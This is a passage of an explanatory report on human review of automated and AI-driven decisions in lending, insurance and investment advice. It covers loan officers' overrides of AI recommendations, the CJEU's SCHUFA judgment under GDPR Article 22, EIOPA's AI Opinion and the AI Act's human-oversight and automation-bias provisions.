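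The researchers measured the officer's contribution to each approved loan by subtracting the estimated profit under the AI's recommendation from the actual profit, then dividing by the amount lent. For example, if a loan of 100,000 yuan earned 6,000 under the officer's terms and would have earned 6,500 under the AI's, the officer's contribution was −0.5%. The average contribution across all loans was also −0.5%. The median was close to zero, and officers increased the profit in 52% of cases.

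These averages include large gains and large losses. The middle half of the loans alone spanned more than 6 percentage points. Officers did better when their notes contained information that is hard to record on a form, such as why a borrower was facing a lawsuit or whether the family would help with repayments. Such information mattered more when officers approved a loan that the AI had recommended refusing.

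Loan officers did worse when they had a personal connection to the borrower or to the colleague who had brought in the application. They also did worse when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and at the end of the day on Fridays, when they may have been trying to meet a weekly target. They contributed less when applications were complicated, during busy periods and in the half hour before dinner, although the effects of fatigue were fairly small. Complexity and fatigue together explained more of the variation in officers' results than either personal incentives or the information in their notes.

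In July 2024, the lender began explicitly weighing defaults in officers' evaluations. Afterwards, the information in officers' notes helped more and most of the incentive problems shrank, though pressure from colleagues' approval numbers did not. Complexity and fatigue did more harm, perhaps because officers now had to think harder about each loan. Managers who want better overrides may therefore need to reduce caseloads as well as change bonuses.

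The study covers only approved loans, so it cannot show how much money officers saved by refusing bad borrowers, or how many good ones they turned away. The comparison is also awkward for loans that the AI recommended refusing, because following its advice would have meant no loan and no profit. The main calculation uses the interest rate that the AI suggested for them anyway. When the researchers instead assumed that the lender would have lent the money to someone else at the average rate, they reached the same conclusions about when officers help. The average of −0.5% is therefore less informative than the differences between officers' good and bad overrides.

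### How much is known about advisers

Few of the people in these studies do the job of Denise's agent or Ray's adviser. The studies also differ in whether reviewers had access to anything that the software had missed or misread:

| Study | Who made the final decision | What they had besides the software's output and data |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 27 savings bank employees | Nothing |
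| Gaudeul and colleagues | 705 banking and 706 human resources professionals | Nothing |
| Sele and Chugunova | 184 participants, many of them students | Nothing |
| Kupfer and colleagues | 93 participants, mostly students | Application details that the dashboard had misjudged |
| Costello and colleagues | Suppliers giving credit to other firms | Their own dealings with the customer |
| Chen and colleagues | Loan officers | A conversation with the applicant |

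Only the 27 employees from the German savings bank reviewed an AI's investment advice for customers. The 190 private bankers are advisers, but they gave advice without first seeing an AI's recommendation. None of these studies gave a faulty recommendation to an insurance agent or broker, so any claim about how often Denise's agent would correct one is an inference from people with other jobs.

Reviewers who saw the same facts as the software did not clearly improve its accuracy in either the savings bank or the Swiss experiment, although one involved professionals and the other mostly young people with no relevant experience. Insurance agents would probably not do much better by rereading a form. The lending studies suggest that a conversation with the customer can help, which is encouraging for agents because talking to customers is most of their job. But a loan officer's question about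 a lawsuit bears fairly clearly on repayment, while an agent may have to ask about a customer's whole family before learning anything that changes the recommendation.

Differences in pay are harder to account for. Most of the experiments rewarded accurate predictions or profitable choices, whereas many agents earn a commission when they sell. The Chinese officers' results suggest that sales targets can make overrides worse, so an experiment that pays people to be accurate probably overstates how well agents on commission override recommendations. Experiments are also short. An agent who has seen the software give sensible answers for two years may check it less carefully than a participant who first used it an hour ago and knows that researchers are watching.

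Insurers and banks could fill much of this gap themselves. *Check the box!* suggests deliberately programming errors into a system and pointing them out to users who miss them. If an insurer gave each of its 200 agents five invented customers, each with a wrong recommendation, it could use the 1,000 reviews to estimate the share of errors its agents catch to within about 3 percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if agents differ a lot. Five cases are too few to judge any one agent. The insurer would also need to include customers for whom an unusual recommendation is correct, because an agent who rejects everything would catch every error.

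## The SCHUFA judgment and the right to human intervention in the EU

Whether an intermediary really reviews the software's output also matters in European law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts important decisions that software makes without real human involvement. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which tells national courts how to interpret EU law, applied Article 22 to SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The court held that a credit score can itself be a decision, even when a bank formally decides whether to lend.

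### When Article 22 applies

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The SCHUFA judgment (CJEU, *OQ v Land Hessen*, 2023) separates this into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be solely automated, and it must have one of those effects.

The GDPR does not define "decision". The CJEU interprets it broadly, so the term can cover a calculation about someone as well as a formal acceptance or refusal.

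A decision can be solely automated even if people take part in the process around it, as when Denise's agent types in her answers and reads out the price.

A legal effect is a change in someone's rights or duties, such as the cancellation of her insurance policy. "Similarly significant" is vaguer, but the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A refusal of life insurance is comparable if the applicant needs the cover to protect her family. A higher price is harder to classify. Denise could probably absorb an extra €5 a month, but a price she cannot afford has almost the same effect as a refusal.

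Colorado's right to human review applies only after an adverse outcome. Article 22 has no such limit, so in the EU it could also cover software that wrongly approved Marcus for risky options trades. He would have little reason to complain about an approval, but the CJEU treats the article as a general prohibition, so a firm can breach it even if no customer invokes it. A firm therefore needs to know that an exception applies before it lets software make such decisions.

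### The exceptions and the customer's rights

Article 22 allows solely automated decisions in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or carrying out a contract with the customer.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and protects the customer's rights and interests.
- The customer has explicitly consented.

An insurer would most naturally rely on the first exception, because it has to assess Denise before it can insure her. But an underwriter could assess her instead, so it is debatable whether an automated decision is necessary. On a strict reading, the exception would hardly ever apply, because a person can make most of these decisions, if slowly. A looser reading would let an insurer automate when it has more applications than its underwriters can handle.

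A firm also may not base a solely automated decision on health data unless the customer has explicitly consented to their use, or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. Either way, the firm must have suitable safeguards. Information about Denise's beta-blocker is health data, so her insurer can't rely on the contract exception alone and will probably need her explicit consent. This restriction doesn't apply to a bank that looks only at income and debts.

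When a firm relies on the contract or on consent, the customer has at least the rights to obtain human intervention, to express her point of view and to contest the decision. The CJEU held that if the firm relies on a law instead, that law must provide the same three rights.

These rights are most useful together, because an underwriter who only rereads Denise's form is unlikely to add much. Her right to be heard lets her tell him that she takes the drug for migraine, and her right to contest the price gives him a reason to reconsider it.

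Under Article 22, the intervention must come from the data controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the customer's data. For the customer's insurance price, the controller is the insurer. A conversation with an independent broker does not meet this duty unless the insurer has given the broker the power to change the price.

### Why a score can be the decision

SCHUFA sells banks and other firms information about people's creditworthiness. It scores a person by estimating how likely she is to repay, based on the past behaviour of people with similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to delete some that she believed were wrong.

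SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods. It refused to disclose which facts it had used and how it had weighted them, citing trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

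SCHUFA's position has some merit, because a score does not by itself refuse anyone credit, and two banks may treat the same score differently. If every calculation that influenced a lender counted as a decision, a payslip produced by an employer's payroll software might count too.

The CJEU avoided that result by considering how much the lender relied on the score. It first held that "decision" included the calculation of someone's creditworthiness. The calculation was also solely automated, since SCHUFA's software used personal data to estimate whether someone would repay. The Wiesbaden court had found that the bank refused the loan in almost all cases when a consumer's score was too low. The score therefore affected OQ significantly, even though another company sent the refusal.

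The CJEU concluded that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person scored.

The Court also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA's calculation would escape Article 22, although it had largely determined the outcome. OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made an automated decision. The bank would generally be unable to explain the score either, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

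As a result, the credit agency, and not just the lender, has to comply with Article 22, as the lawyer Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. SCHUFA therefore needed an exception of its own. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that a German law on credit scoring was enough, because the law regulated how firms used scores and not how agencies created them. The CJEU left that court to decide whether German law provided a valid exception, according to Michalsons, a law firm.

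### How much reliance is too much

The CJEU did not set a percentage at which a bank relies too strongly on a score. The overall rate of agreement between scores and the bank's decisions can be a misleading measure of that reliance. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan and 100 of them have a low score. The bank refuses 97 of those 100, and it also refuses 300 of the other 900 for other reasons. Its decisions match the scores in only about 70% of cases, which may look like independent judgement. But an applicant with a low score has a 97% chance of refusal, and that kind of figure mattered in OQ's case.

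Even that figure does not prove that the bank's staff defer to the score, since people with low scores may also have large debts. A better test compares applicants just above and just below the bank's cutoff score, whose finances should be nearly the same. If the bank refuses 30% of those just above it and 95% of those just below, the score probably explains most of the difference.

In the traffic-light system that HIIG described, a red signal leads to a solely automated refusal, because the staff who deal with the customer cannot change it. A yellow signal is harder to classify. An analyst makes the bank's decision, but if analysts refuse nearly everyone with a poor score from the credit bureau, the score could still count as an automated decision by the bureau.

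### What a firm must explain

A customer who wants to contest a decision has to know roughly how the firm reached it. The GDPR entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision, but the SCHUFA judgment did not settle how much information firms must give. The CJEU returned to the question in February 2025, in a case about an Austrian mobile phone contract.

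The phone company had refused the customer because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The refusal was puzzling because her credit score was good, according to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). According to Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give her meaningful information.

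In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the CJEU held that a customer may ask for the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data (quoted in the German blog datenschutz notizen). The firm must explain them concisely and in a form she can easily understand. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision.

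The firm does not have to disclose its algorithm, and a formula with hundreds of weights would be useless to most customers. If the firm believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must take the matter to an authority or court, which weighs the firm's interests against the customer's, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). A credit agency can therefore no longer refuse to explain a score just by citing trade secrets, as SCHUFA tried to do.

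The insurer could tell Denise that it treated the beta-blocker as a sign of heart disease, and what she would have paid without it. She would see the mistake at once, whereas a statement that the insurer considers "age, health and medication" would be true but useless to her. The specific explanation would also help the agent, who could ask about the drug before she had to complain.

### When an agent only passes on a refusal

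Suppose the insurer's software refuses Denise instead of charging her more, and the agent calls to tell her. The refusal probably meets all three conditions of Article 22. Even if the agent is well informed, he has no influence on the result.

The EU's data protection authorities addressed this situation in joint guidelines completed in 2018. If an employee routinely applies the software's results without really influencing them, the decisions are still solely automated. A firm cannot avoid Article 22 by inventing a role for a person. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

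The answer depends on how much power and information the agent has. The answers below are inferences from the judgment and the guidelines, and a court might disagree with the less certain ones.

| What the agent can do | Is the refusal solely automated? |
|---|---|
| Tell Denise about it | Yes |
| Correct her answers so that the software decides again | Probably, because the software still makes each decision |
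| Ask an underwriter to reconsider it afterwards | Yes, but the underwriter may provide the human intervention she is entitled to |
| Override it, without seeing her medical answers or the reasons | Probably, because he has no basis for disagreeing |
| Override it before it takes effect, with her answers, the reasons and time to question her | Probably not, if he actually considers her case |

The SCHUFA judgment could also apply to a company that sells the insurer risk scores. If the insurer refuses nearly everyone with a bad score, the score may itself be the decision. Denise could then demand an explanation from the supplier, which would help if the insurer did not know how the supplier had calculated the score.

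A reviewer with the formal power to override software may still be unable to use it. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) warns that reviewers may not do so because they fear the consequences if the software later proves right. It describes software that Poland's public employment services used between 2014 and 2019 to sort jobseekers into three groups, which received different levels of support. Advisers could override the result, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

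The paper recommends that an organisation treat the software as if it were deciding by itself when staff rely heavily on its recommendations. The paper does not claim to interpret the law, but its advice is a sensible precaution for an insurer that is unsure how heavily its agents rely on the software. The insurer could offer explanations and appeals as if Article 22 applied, and would then have less to fix if a court later decided that it did.

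Article 22 can also give firms an incentive to involve a person just enough for a decision to count as human. If a person plays a real part in a refusal, the customer generally loses the specific rights that apply to solely automated decisions. She may still be better off if an experienced underwriter has spoken to her, but not if a hurried employee has done only the minimum review of her file.

For many customers, an automated decision with a clear explanation and an easy appeal may be better than a brief human review of every refusal. An insurer that refuses 10,000 applicants a year would need about 1,700 hours to spend ten minutes on each refusal. If 800 applicants object and an underwriter spends an hour on each case, the insurer needs 800 hours, and every review starts with a specific objection. The insurer would still have to check a sample of the other 9,200 refusals, which would otherwise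 receive no review.

### Recommendations a customer can decline

The website's recommendation of a ten-year policy is usually outside Article 22. Denise can reject it, choose another policy or go to another insurer, so the recommendation has no legal effect and probably no similarly significant one. Denise decides how much to rely on the recommendation, whereas in OQ's case the bank relied on the score and she had no say. The prompt about critical illness cover is even less like a decision about Denise, because it affects her only if the agent acts on it.

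She is less free to decline if the software also controls what she can buy. The insurer might offer her only the policy the software recommends, or hide its lifelong policies because a model predicts she would be unprofitable. In practice, the software would then be denying her the other policies, which is closer to the kind of decision Article 22 covers.

An ordinary recommendation can still do more harm than an automated price. If Denise overpays because of her beta-blocker, she loses some money each month, but if she follows the recommendation and dies at 70, her daughter receives nothing. The Bayreuth participants were also free to ignore the chatbot, but it persuaded many of them to choose the worse fund. Article 22 gives customers little protection against persuasive bad advice, so they depend on the separate EU rules for selling insurance and investments.

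### The proposal to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council, which represents the national governments, seems to have been wary of this too, as its first draft appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

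The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a later draft from May, keeps the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision but clarifies the contract exception. Its preamble states that a firm may automate a decision even if a person could make it. If several automated methods would work equally well, the firm should use the least intrusive one.

This would largely settle, in the insurer's favour, the argument about whether it needs to automate Denise's application. But that passage does not remove her rights to human intervention and to contest the result, or the restrictions on using her health data.

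The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and the final wording may differ from the May draft. Negotiations with the European Parliament will begin once Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Parliament had not done so when The Paypers published *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* in late October.

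EU leaders want an agreement before the end of 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). That looks ambitious, since the campaign group noyb counted more than 1,000 proposed amendments on data protection and online privacy in its *Ranking*. Until a new law takes effect, firms in the EU must comply with the current Article 22 as the CJEU interprets it. Britain has already replaced its own version.

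## EU rules for automated insurance and investment advice

Denise's main protection against a bad recommendation is the EU's law on selling insurance, most of which dates from before insurers made much use of AI. EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) explains how that law applies to AI.

EIOPA wrote the Opinion for the national authorities that supervise insurance. It interprets three existing laws: the Insurance Distribution Directive (IDD); Solvency II, which covers insurers' finances and internal controls; and the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers financial firms' computer systems. The Opinion adds no new requirements, but supervisors will probably consult it when they examine a firm, so a firm that departs from it should have a good reason.

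The Opinion covers intermediaries as well as insurers, so a broker who puts a chatbot on her website has to assess its risks. The Opinion doesn't cover AI that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, which includes AI that assesses risks or sets prices for life and health insurance. In Denise's case, it covers the website's recommendation and the prompt on the agent's screen, but not her price. The insurance laws still apply to the price, which EIOPA left out only to avoid overlapping with the AI Act.

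### Matching the controls to the impact

EIOPA expects a firm to assess how an AI system could affect customers and the firm itself, and then choose proportionate measures. The assessment should consider how sensitive the data are, how many customers the system affects, whether any of them are vulnerable, and how far the system acts on its own. It should also consider whether customers use the system directly, and whether the insurance is compulsory or important for access to financial services.

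A tool that drafts internal emails would need only a brief assessment. The website's recommendations need a fuller one, because they reach customers without a person checking them and a mistake could leave a family without cover. The prompt to sell critical illness cover also needs more assessment than the email tool, though the insurer might overlook this because only staff see the prompt. EIOPA distinguishes customer-facing systems from internal ones that do not involve decisions with a direct effect on customers, and the prompt is meant to influence what customers buy.

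The firm then chooses measures from six areas: fairness, data, record keeping, explainability, human oversight, and accuracy and security. One insurer might have an agent approve every recommendation. Another might let customers buy directly, test the software each month on invented customers and have an expert check a sample of real sales. Either approach could satisfy the Opinion if the measures fit the impact. Because an insurer that underestimates the impact can justify weak controls, a supervisor has to check the impact assessment as well as the controls.

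### Who oversees the software

EIOPA assigns most of the oversight of AI to people who don't deal with customers. The insurer's board or equivalent body is responsible for the overall use of AI and must know enough to understand the risks. Compliance and audit staff check that the firm follows the law, and the data protection officer checks how it uses personal data. Actuaries oversee AI in their own areas, such as the insurer's overall underwriting policy. A firm may also appoint an AI officer or set up a committee. It can outsource some of the oversight, but it remains responsible.

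EIOPA also expects firms to train the relevant staff for their roles and to write down procedures for escalating problems. It leaves insurers to write their own rules on when an agent must review a case, how many cases a person should see and when an override is justified.

This flexibility is reasonable because a rule that made sense for life insurance would be far too expensive for a €20 travel policy. But the insurer that writes the rules also pays for the reviews, so it has an incentive to refer too few cases. Whether enough cases are reviewed therefore depends largely on whether supervisors challenge the insurer. From August 2027, two years after the Opinion's publication, EIOPA plans to look at how supervisors are applying it.

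### Using people to make up for poor explanations

It is often impossible to explain fully how an AI that processes text or images arrived at a result. EIOPA accepts that an insurer may use such a system if there is no suitable alternative. To compensate, the insurer may need tighter limits on the system and more human oversight.

This can work well if the reviewer has another way to check the result. For example, if an AI estimates the cost of repairing a car from a photograph, a claims handler can look at the photograph and see that the AI missed a broken headlight, even if nobody can explain why it did.

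Human review works less well when an AI combines several hundred facts about a driver into a price. An underwriter can't repeat the calculation in her head, and without knowing which facts raised the price, she has little basis for changing it. In Lu's experiment with loan evaluators, overrides were more accurate when evaluators could see the main factors behind a recommendation. If a firm relies on reviewers because it cannot explain its software, those reviewers may therefore be least able to help.

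The insurer has better options for a price like this. EIOPA suggests using complex AI only to challenge and fine-tune a traditional model that is easier to explain. The insurer can also use a tool that estimates how much each fact contributed to a particular result, although it should document the tool's assumptions and limitations. If the tool indicates that a change of address caused most of a driver's price increase, a broker can at least check that the insurer has the right address.

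### What insurers should tell agents

Under paragraph 3.28 of the Opinion, insurers should, where relevant, tell intermediaries when a decision is based on AI, so that the intermediaries can meet their own legal duties to customers.

This is useful, but it gives an intermediary little information to act on. Suppose an insurer refuses to cover a customer's new house and tells her broker only that an AI made the decision. The broker knows to be careful, but not what to check. If the insurer adds that the AI placed the house in a flood zone and often gets the location of new houses wrong, the broker can look at a map and send a correction. Paragraph 3.28 does not call for the insurer to share these details, and it does not give the broker power to change the decision.

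EIOPA expects insurers to tell customers when they are dealing with an AI system and, if asked, to explain in simple language how AI influenced a decision that materially affects them. It would make sense for insurers to send the broker the same explanation without waiting for the customer to ask, since the broker is more likely to know how to use it.

### Objections from insurers and customers

Insurance Europe, the federation of national insurance associations, thought a draft of the Opinion went too far. Its *Response to EIOPA consultation paper on its Opinion on AI governance* (2025) objected to the frequent use of "should", arguing that supervisors might treat suggestions as obligations even though EIOPA had promised not to add requirements. The federation wanted EIOPA to tie each expectation to a specific law or label it as a suggestion.

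The objection has some merit. The final Opinion cites legal provisions at the start of each section but still uses "should" throughout, for example in paragraph 3.28. An insurer could fairly ask which legal provision requires it to tell a broker that it used AI.

Insurance Europe also argued that it is enough for people to oversee the system as a whole, rather than every run, and to intervene only in material decisions and anomalies. A motor insurer that issues 100,000 quotes a day cannot have a person review each one, but overseeing the system as a whole would not reveal that Denise has a dependent daughter. The final Opinion doesn't adopt the federation's wording. In practice, insurers still got most of what they wanted, because the Opinion mainly describes oversight of systems and never requires a person to review each case.

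BETTER FINANCE, a European federation that represents investors and users of financial services, supported the draft but wanted more protection for customers. Commain argued in *BETTER FINANCE responds to EIOPA's Public Consultation on the Opinion on AI* that a right to complain helps customers only if they know the firm used AI, so firms should tell them about any AI used to provide the product and where to find out what data it uses. Under the final Opinion, customers have to ask how AI influenced a decision, and Denise is unlikely to ask about a prompt she cannot see.

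Commain also proposed that an insurer that cannot explain a model's output should be able to have a person process the same data and compare the results. The Opinion does not include this, but it is a good idea if the person works without first seeing the AI's answer, so that they can't simply defer to it. The insurer could check only a sample. At half an hour each, reviewing 50,000 applications a year would take 25,000 hours, while reviewing a random sample of 500 would take 250. The comparison would show where the software's results differ from the experts', but not which are right, and both would miss anything left out of the application form.

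### The duty to match the customer's needs

Whoever sells a policy must obtain information from the customer before applying the IDD's demands and needs test, and must act honestly, fairly and professionally in the customer's best interests. These duties apply to websites as well as agents. A seller that gives advice must also make a personal recommendation and explain why the product would best meet the customer's demands and needs.

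The result depends on what the seller asks. The insurer might argue that the ten-year policy passed the test because it is consistent with everything Denise entered on the website. A supervisor could reply that an insurer can't establish what someone needs from life insurance without asking who depends on them. The supervisor has the better argument, and the cheapest remedy is to add the question to the form. An agent's review is more useful for needs too unusual for a standard question, such as a daughter who will need support for the rest of her life.

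The EU's detailed rules under the IDD require a firm that advises on an insurance policy that is also an investment to assess whether the policy suits the customer. Using an automated or semi-automated system does not reduce that responsibility. This requirement does not cover Denise's ten-year policy, which has no investment element, but it would apply if the website recommended a lifelong policy whose value depended on investment funds.

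The provision also covers semi-automated advice, in which software drafts the recommendation and an agent presents it. The agent's involvement does not excuse faulty software, and an agent who should have noticed the fault is also responsible. The rules let the firm decide how to divide the work.

### Suitability in investment advice

MiFID II, the equivalent law for investments, requires a firm to carry out a suitability assessment when it gives investment advice or manages a client's portfolio. As in insurance, automating all or part of the service does not reduce the firm's responsibility for the assessment.

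ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, explains what this means for automated advice in guidelines that have applied since October 2023. Firms should tell clients exactly how much people are involved and whether clients can ask to speak to a person. Firms should also consider whether an online questionnaire collects enough information by itself, and whether clients can get help from a person while filling it in. ESMA suggests the same alerts and flags for conflicting answers that the SEC's staff suggest.

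ESMA also expects firms to document and test their algorithms, review the advice they produce and suspend the service if an error is likely to lead to unsuitable advice. These expectations are more specific than anything in EIOPA's Opinion, but they do not require an adviser to approve each recommendation. In a statement on AI in May 2024, ESMA added that a firm's management remains responsible for decisions, whether people or AI tools make them.

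If Ray lived in the EU, the firm would have to ask about his other investments where relevant, so it should learn about the $300,000 in his employer's shares. Software could flag any client with more than, say, a quarter of their savings in one company. An adviser would then call Ray instead of waiting for him to book an appointment.

The Retail Investment Strategy, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in May 2023, would strengthen this part of the assessment. The Commission's proposal would require advisers to consider the client's existing portfolio and need for diversification, and to recommend the most cost-efficient of the suitable products with similar features. Software can easily compare costs, and the cost rule resembles the check that Greubel and colleagues proposed.

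The proposal did not require a person to review automated advice. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on the package in December 2025, but firms must follow the existing suitability rules until the new ones take effect.

### What the AI Act treats as high-risk

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, applies to every industry and reserves its strictest duties for high-risk systems. An annex lists the high-risk uses. The two relevant here are assessing whether individuals are creditworthy and assessing risks or setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance.

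The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III*, published in May 2026, limit the credit category to essential services, such as mortgages, ordinary loans and credit card limits. The law firm William Fry's summary, *High Risk AI in Financial Services*, adds that the insurance category excludes systems used only for separate tasks, such as handling claims or designing products.

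| Use of AI | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Scoring an applicant for a consumer loan or mortgage | Yes, even if a credit agency produces the score and a bank makes the decision |
| Scoring an applicant for a premium credit card or holiday loan | No |
| Setting a loan's interest rate | Only if the same system also assesses creditworthiness |
| Assessing risk or setting the price for life or health insurance | Yes |
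| Handling insurance claims | No |
| Assessing whether a product suits a customer | Not under the credit category, and no other category clearly covers it |

Ordinary product advice is therefore generally not high-risk. The Act's strictest duties would apply to an AI system that set Denise's price, but not to one that recommended a ten-year policy, although the recommendation could cost her family far more. The duties probably would not apply to software that decided whether Marcus could trade options either, because the draft does not count access to complex investments as an essential service.

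The draft also excludes AI that helps people complete a credit application, even if it tells them how their answers would affect their chances of approval. Such a tool could help applicants avoid mistakes, but it could also show dishonest applicants which answers to change.

A high-risk system usually remains high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. For example, the European Commission treats software that flags public benefit applications for further investigation as high-risk, because the flag affects whether and when people receive the benefit. By the same reasoning, software that selects which life insurance applications go to an underwriter is probably high-risk.

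The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks. One of the draft's examples is AI that summarises medical reports for an official who must still review the relevant information in them. An insurer might claim the same exemption for software that summarises a doctor's letter for an underwriter. However, if the underwriter reads only the summary, an omission could determine the decision. The exemption does not apply to systems that profile individuals, so it is unlikely to cover a system that scores individual borrowers or prices individuals' policies.

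The guidelines could still change, and the final version is due by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High Risk Guidelines* (2026). They are not binding, and only the CJEU can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, as the Commission notes in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI general principles* (2026). Hadjistyllis (2026) therefore slightly overstates their role in *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems*, a summary for Europe's actuarial association, by describing them as deciding whether the Act covers pricing models for life and health insurance.

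Much of the uncertainty concerns older models. The Act applies only to software that meets its definition of AI, which excludes programs that only follow rules written by people. The traffic-light systems that HIIG described mostly work this way, so many of them may fall outside the Act even though they refuse loans. Some conventional statistical models may also fall outside it. A customer's protection under the Act could depend on how her insurer built its software, even though she receives the same price either way. The insurance laws avoid this problem because, as EIOPA notes, they require proper controls on mathematical models whether or not those models count as AI.

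### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The people who oversee it must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limitations, and notice when it is not working properly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
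- intervene in its operation or stop it.

Under Article 26, the firm that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An insurer that develops its own pricing AI has the duties of both developer and user.

The Act does not require anyone to approve each price. It requires two people to confirm a result only for certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features. An insurer could therefore price Denise's policy automatically while underwriters monitor the system and step in when necessary. Her agent would be one of the overseers only if the insurer gave him the training and authority.

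The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a firm bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision significantly harms them. This right applies even if a person made the final decision, whereas the GDPR's right depends on whether the decision was solely automated. A bank therefore cannot avoid explaining a loan refusal by adding a loan officer at the end of the process.

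### The problem with requiring awareness of automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 of the Act is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they doubt it will do much to prevent that bias.

Article 14 places the duty on the provider, which controls the design of the screen and the instructions. But automation bias also depends on workload, training, fatigue and whether people have to account for their decisions, and the firm using the system controls these. A software company can warn underwriters about automation bias, but it cannot stop their employer from giving them 80 cases a day. Article 26, which sets out the duties of the firm using the system, does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the two articles should be read together, so that the firm also has to deal with the causes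 it controls. This interpretation is reasonable, but a court might not accept it.

Providers may also decide that a warning in the manual is enough, although the experiment at the University of Graz suggests that it isn't. Participants who were warned checked more but did not choose significantly better. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that Article 14 requires effective oversight, and conclude that providers should have to take measures that reduce the bias. Some of the best measures, such as a lighter workload, may not make anyone more aware of it.

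The Act also does not address algorithm aversion. A provider could therefore protect itself by designing a system that encourages reviewers to reject the system's output, for example by requiring a written reason for accepting a recommendation but not for changing one. Reviewers would then make more needless changes, and customers would bear part of the harm. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have preferred human mistakes to handing decisions to machines. That preference is hard to defend when a reviewer wrongly raises someone's premium, because the customer pays the same whether a person or a machine made the mistake.

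Proving a violation would be difficult. An underwriter who accepts one wrong price may have been biased, or may have considered the case carefully and made a mistake. Establishing a pattern takes many decisions, and recreating the conditions in an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on psychologists who examine the firm's records. Timestamps could help by showing, for example, that an underwriter accepted 60 prices in 20 minutes and so is unlikely to have thought about each one.

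A court would also need to know what the right decision was, which is not always clear. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose provider considers it fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. If the system selects four of ten men and three of ten women, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system fails that test. A reviewer might still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law does not rely on a fixed threshold.

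Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards under the Act refer to current research on automation bias, perhaps with a checklist of causes and remedies. A checklist would be more useful to a bank than a general duty of awareness because it can cover workload and the order in which reviewers see information. Standards could also require firms to test reviewers with planted errors, as *Check the box!* suggests.

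### The delay until December 2027

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the annex, including credit scoring and life and health insurance. The stated reason is that technical standards and the national bodies needed to apply the Act were behind schedule. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

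The delay leaves a gap in the guidance on Denise's price. EIOPA excluded AI pricing of life insurance from its Opinion because the AI Act would cover it, but the Act's duties will not start for more than a year. Until then, her insurer must still comply with the insurance laws and the GDPR. It could also follow the Opinion voluntarily, which would be sensible preparation because the Opinion is based on principles similar to the Act's.

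The gap may last much longer for some systems. If a private firm starts using a high-risk system before 2 December 2027, the Act will not apply to that system unless its design changes significantly on or after that date. Someone who applies for life insurance in 2030 could therefore be given a price set by an AI system that never had to meet Article 14. Insurers update their pricing models regularly, and they may disagree with supervisors about whether an update is a significant change in design.

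The same amendments weakened a duty that also covers AI outside the high-risk categories. Firms previously had to ensure that staff and others using AI on their behalf knew enough about it. They now have to take measures to help them develop that knowledge. The change matters for agents who use recommendation software because most of the Act's other rules on human oversight do not apply to them. An insurer might meet the weaker duty by offering its agents a short online course, even if they finish it without knowing when the software is likely to be wrong.

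## Targeted support in Britain and checks on AI recommendations in Hong Kong

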